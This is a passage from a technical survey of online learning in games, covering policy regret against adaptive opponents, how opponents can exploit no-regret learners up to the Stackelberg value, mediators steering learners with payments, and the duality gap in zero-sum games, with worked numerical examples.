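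### Newer results on adaptive opponents

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues compare the player with alternatives that can include conditional strategies, such as tit-for-tat. If both neighbors play tit-for-tat, each has an ordinary regret of about $0.4T$. Under the new measure, each has a total regret of at most 0.4, which is the gain from staying indoors on the last morning.

The paper proves that this regret can vanish only if the alternative strategy changes slowly and neither that strategy nor the opponents have perfect memory. One proof uses an opponent who decides at the start to reward, in round 2, whichever of two actions the player is less likely to take. The opponent's own response in that round fixes its moves for the rest of the game.

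The positive results need further assumptions. The simplest algorithm adjusts the strategy by gradient steps and bounds a weaker regret that considers one change at a time. Its theorem for two players requires the opponent's probability of any action after one history to be at least 7/8 of its probability after any other. A neighbor could shovel with probability 53% after the player shovelled and 47% after the player did not, but could not be much more responsive.

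A second algorithm allows opponents who react more strongly, such as a tit-for-tat neighbor who acts at random one morning in ten. The opponents must change their strategies slowly, and after each round the player must learn their full conditional strategies, not just their moves. The number of rounds needed for an average regret of $\epsilon$ grows like $\epsilon^{-4}$, so halving the regret takes 16 times as many rounds.

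Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ by learning a model of how the opponent responds. The result requires that the opponent's policy in each episode be a fixed function of the player's last $m$ policies, and that small changes in the player's policy cause only small changes in the response. A rival who retaliates as soon as a price falls below an exact threshold can violate the second condition.

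The algorithm commits to one policy for a stretch of episodes, doubling the maximum length with each new stretch, and ends a stretch early if the data contradict its model. As in c.GP-MW, the rate is better because a fixed unknown function determines what happens, so the algorithm can accumulate evidence about it. Arora also proves that policy regret can't grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$ in general, even when the opponent doesn't react.

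### Opponents who exploit a learner

An opponent who knows that a player is a no-regret learner can exploit this. Suppose one driver in the road game takes road M every clear morning. The learning driver earns 0.4 if it shares M and 0.6 if it takes road S, so it learns to take S. The other driver then has M to itself and earns 0.9. The learner has almost no regret, but it earns less than the 0.75 that each driver would average by taking turns on M.

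The 0.9 is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy to which the other player responds optimally. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can earn at least this much against any no-regret learner, and no more if the learner has only two actions. If the learner has three or more actions, the opponent can sometimes earn more.

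For example, an opponent might have two moves, X and Y, and a learner three actions. Each cell gives the learner's reward followed by the opponent's.

| Learner's action | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

An opponent that commits to a fixed mixture of X and Y earns at most 0.5. It would earn more when the learner plays C only if it played Y more than half the time, but the learner would then prefer B.

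Suppose the opponent plays X for 5,000 rounds and then Y for 5,000, and the learner always takes the action with the highest past total, as multiplicative weights nearly does in a long game. The learner takes A in the first half. When the opponent switches to Y, A's total stays at 3,000 while C's rises from 2,500, so C takes the lead after 1,000 rounds. B's total starts from zero and catches up with C's only at the end. The learner therefore takes C for the last 4,000 rounds, and the opponent earns 7,000, or 0.7 per round.

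The learner earns 5,000, the same as if it had played B or C in every round, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 2,000, because playing B would have doubled its payoff in every round where it played C. Deng and colleagues prove in general that when a learner has low swap regret, its opponent can earn at most the Stackelberg value per round, plus an amount that becomes negligible.

Low swap regret does not always protect learners from a strategic opponent. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each want to match an opponent's move, and the opponent wants the learners to differ from each other. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour method, which guarantees low swap regret. If the opponent repeated one move, the learners would soon agree on it. By alternating between two moves, the opponent keeps each learner choosing them with nearly equal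 probability. Because the learners draw their actions independently, they differ about half the time.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) shows that when players have limited budgets, the forecasting approach that prevents manipulation no longer ensures low regret, so a learner needs a separate method for each goal.

Low swap regret doesn't guarantee a good reward either. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that when both players have low swap regret, at least one would do significantly better by committing to its Stackelberg strategy in almost every game where no pair of single actions is a Nash equilibrium. Finding that strategy requires knowing the other player's payoffs, and learning the strategy through play can take exponentially many rounds. Computing the best way to exploit a no-regret learner is also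 computationally hard in general, according to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026).

In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, exploiting a no-regret learner can bring only small gains. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use penalty kicks as their example in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026). A goalkeeper leans towards the side that past kicks favored, and the kicker anticipates this. The kicker's total gain above the value of the game can't exceed the goalkeeper's regret, which for Hedge is at most 59 over 10,000 kicks. The paper also shows that noise in the goalkeeper's information doesn't remove the kicker's advantage. With learning rates that fall like $1/\sqrt t$, as in c.GP-MW, the kicker can still gain an amount of order $\sqrt T$ under suitable conditions.

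### Mediators who steer the players

A mediator can use the same predictability to help the players or for its own ends. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, a mediator chooses the contexts that the players see, recommends actions and makes payments. Each player has low regret within every context and keeps a separate learning state for each context, as in the separate-weights form of c.GP-MW. The mediator can therefore start an experiment with a fresh learner by showing a new context.

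The mediator doesn't know what the players want. It offers payments for particular actions and infers differences in utility from the players' choices. The number of rounds this takes grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for accuracy $\varepsilon$. The mediator then steers the players to the correlated equilibrium it prefers. After $T$ rounds, the shortfall from that equilibrium shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment like $T^{-1/8}$, up to logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is about 0.03 and the average payment about 0.18 after a million rounds, and halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds.

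Steering players to an outcome that is not an equilibrium costs more. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that information, even combined with payments that vanish on average, is not always enough. For example, to keep both drivers on road S on clear mornings, a planner would have to pay each of them 0.4 every clear morning, because either could earn 0.9 instead of 0.5 by moving to M. The planner could have them take turns on M without any lasting payment.

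### Distance from equilibrium play

In a zero-sum game, a natural alternative to regret is the duality gap, the two players' combined gain from best replies. Suppose the row player uses mixed strategy $x_t$, the column player uses $y_t$, and $M(z_t)$ is the row player's payoff matrix in the current context. The gap is

$$\text{Gap}_t=\max_i\,\big(M(z_t)\,y_t\big)_i-\min_j\,\big(x_t^{\top}M(z_t)\big)_j .$$

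It is zero exactly when the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

If the sum of the gaps is small, both players have low contextual regret. In each round, a player gains at least as much by switching to the best reply as by switching to any fixed policy, so the sum of the two players' contextual regrets, calculated from their mixed strategies, is at most $\sum_t \text{Gap}_t$. Abe and colleagues note the corresponding fact for games without contexts.

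The reverse is false. In matching pennies, suppose the players cycle through the pairs (heads, heads), (heads, tails), (tails, tails) and (tails, heads). Each earns 1/2 on average and would have earned the same by always choosing heads or always choosing tails, so both have zero regret. Yet in every round the loser could have gained 1 by switching, so the gap is always at its maximum. The players' long-run averages, half heads and half tails, do form an equilibrium. Low regret ensures this in zero-sum games, but it guarantees nothing about any single round.

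One player alone can't make the gap small, because it also depends on the opponent. A player using its equilibrium strategy can also have high regret, as happened against the rock-paper-scissors opponent who favored one move at a time. For example, if a goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time on wet days, a kicker who picks sides evenly scores half the time on those days, while one who always kicks right scores 70% of the time. The even kicker's contextual regret therefore grows by 0.2 on average with every wet-day kick.

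Research on the equilibrium gap therefore usually assumes control over both players. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* has both players run the same method. The payoff for each pair of actions is a weighted sum of the context's features, with separate weights for each pair, so two hotels with five prices each and four market features have 100 weights to learn. In each round, the method computes a slightly smoothed equilibrium of the estimated game and adds exploration. Its regret grows sublinearly with the number of rounds.

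The zero-sum assumption does not fit the paper's example of competing hotels well, since the paper notes that both hotels may profit from higher prices when demand is high.

In games without contexts, the Thompson sampling version of the hotel-pricing method has a total gap of order $T^{3/4}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for the method of Abe and colleagues. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000 versus 100, ignoring constants. The $\sqrt T$ rate requires a unique equilibrium and normal noise with known variance, while the $T^{3/4}$ rate allows several equilibria. Abe and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the $\sqrt T$ rate in the worst case.

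### Choosing a measure

| The others | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| A large crowd, or opponents whose moves do not depend on the player's | Contextual regret |
| Unknown and possibly hostile | Contextual regret, as a guarantee that holds whatever they do |
| One opponent who knows the player's method and plans ahead | Contextual swap regret |
| A few opponents who respond to recent moves and soon forget | Policy regret |
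| Partners who could keep to an agreement | Average reward, compared with what the agreement would give |
| The other side of a zero-sum game, when one designer trains both | Duality gap |

A player who doesn't know which row applies can test it by holding one policy fixed for a block of rounds, then another, and checking whether the others play differently in the same contexts. The player can detect tit-for-tat within a round or two. The test is risky if an opponent never forgives. If a neighbor stops shovelling for good after one missed morning, the player learns this only once the cooperation has ended.
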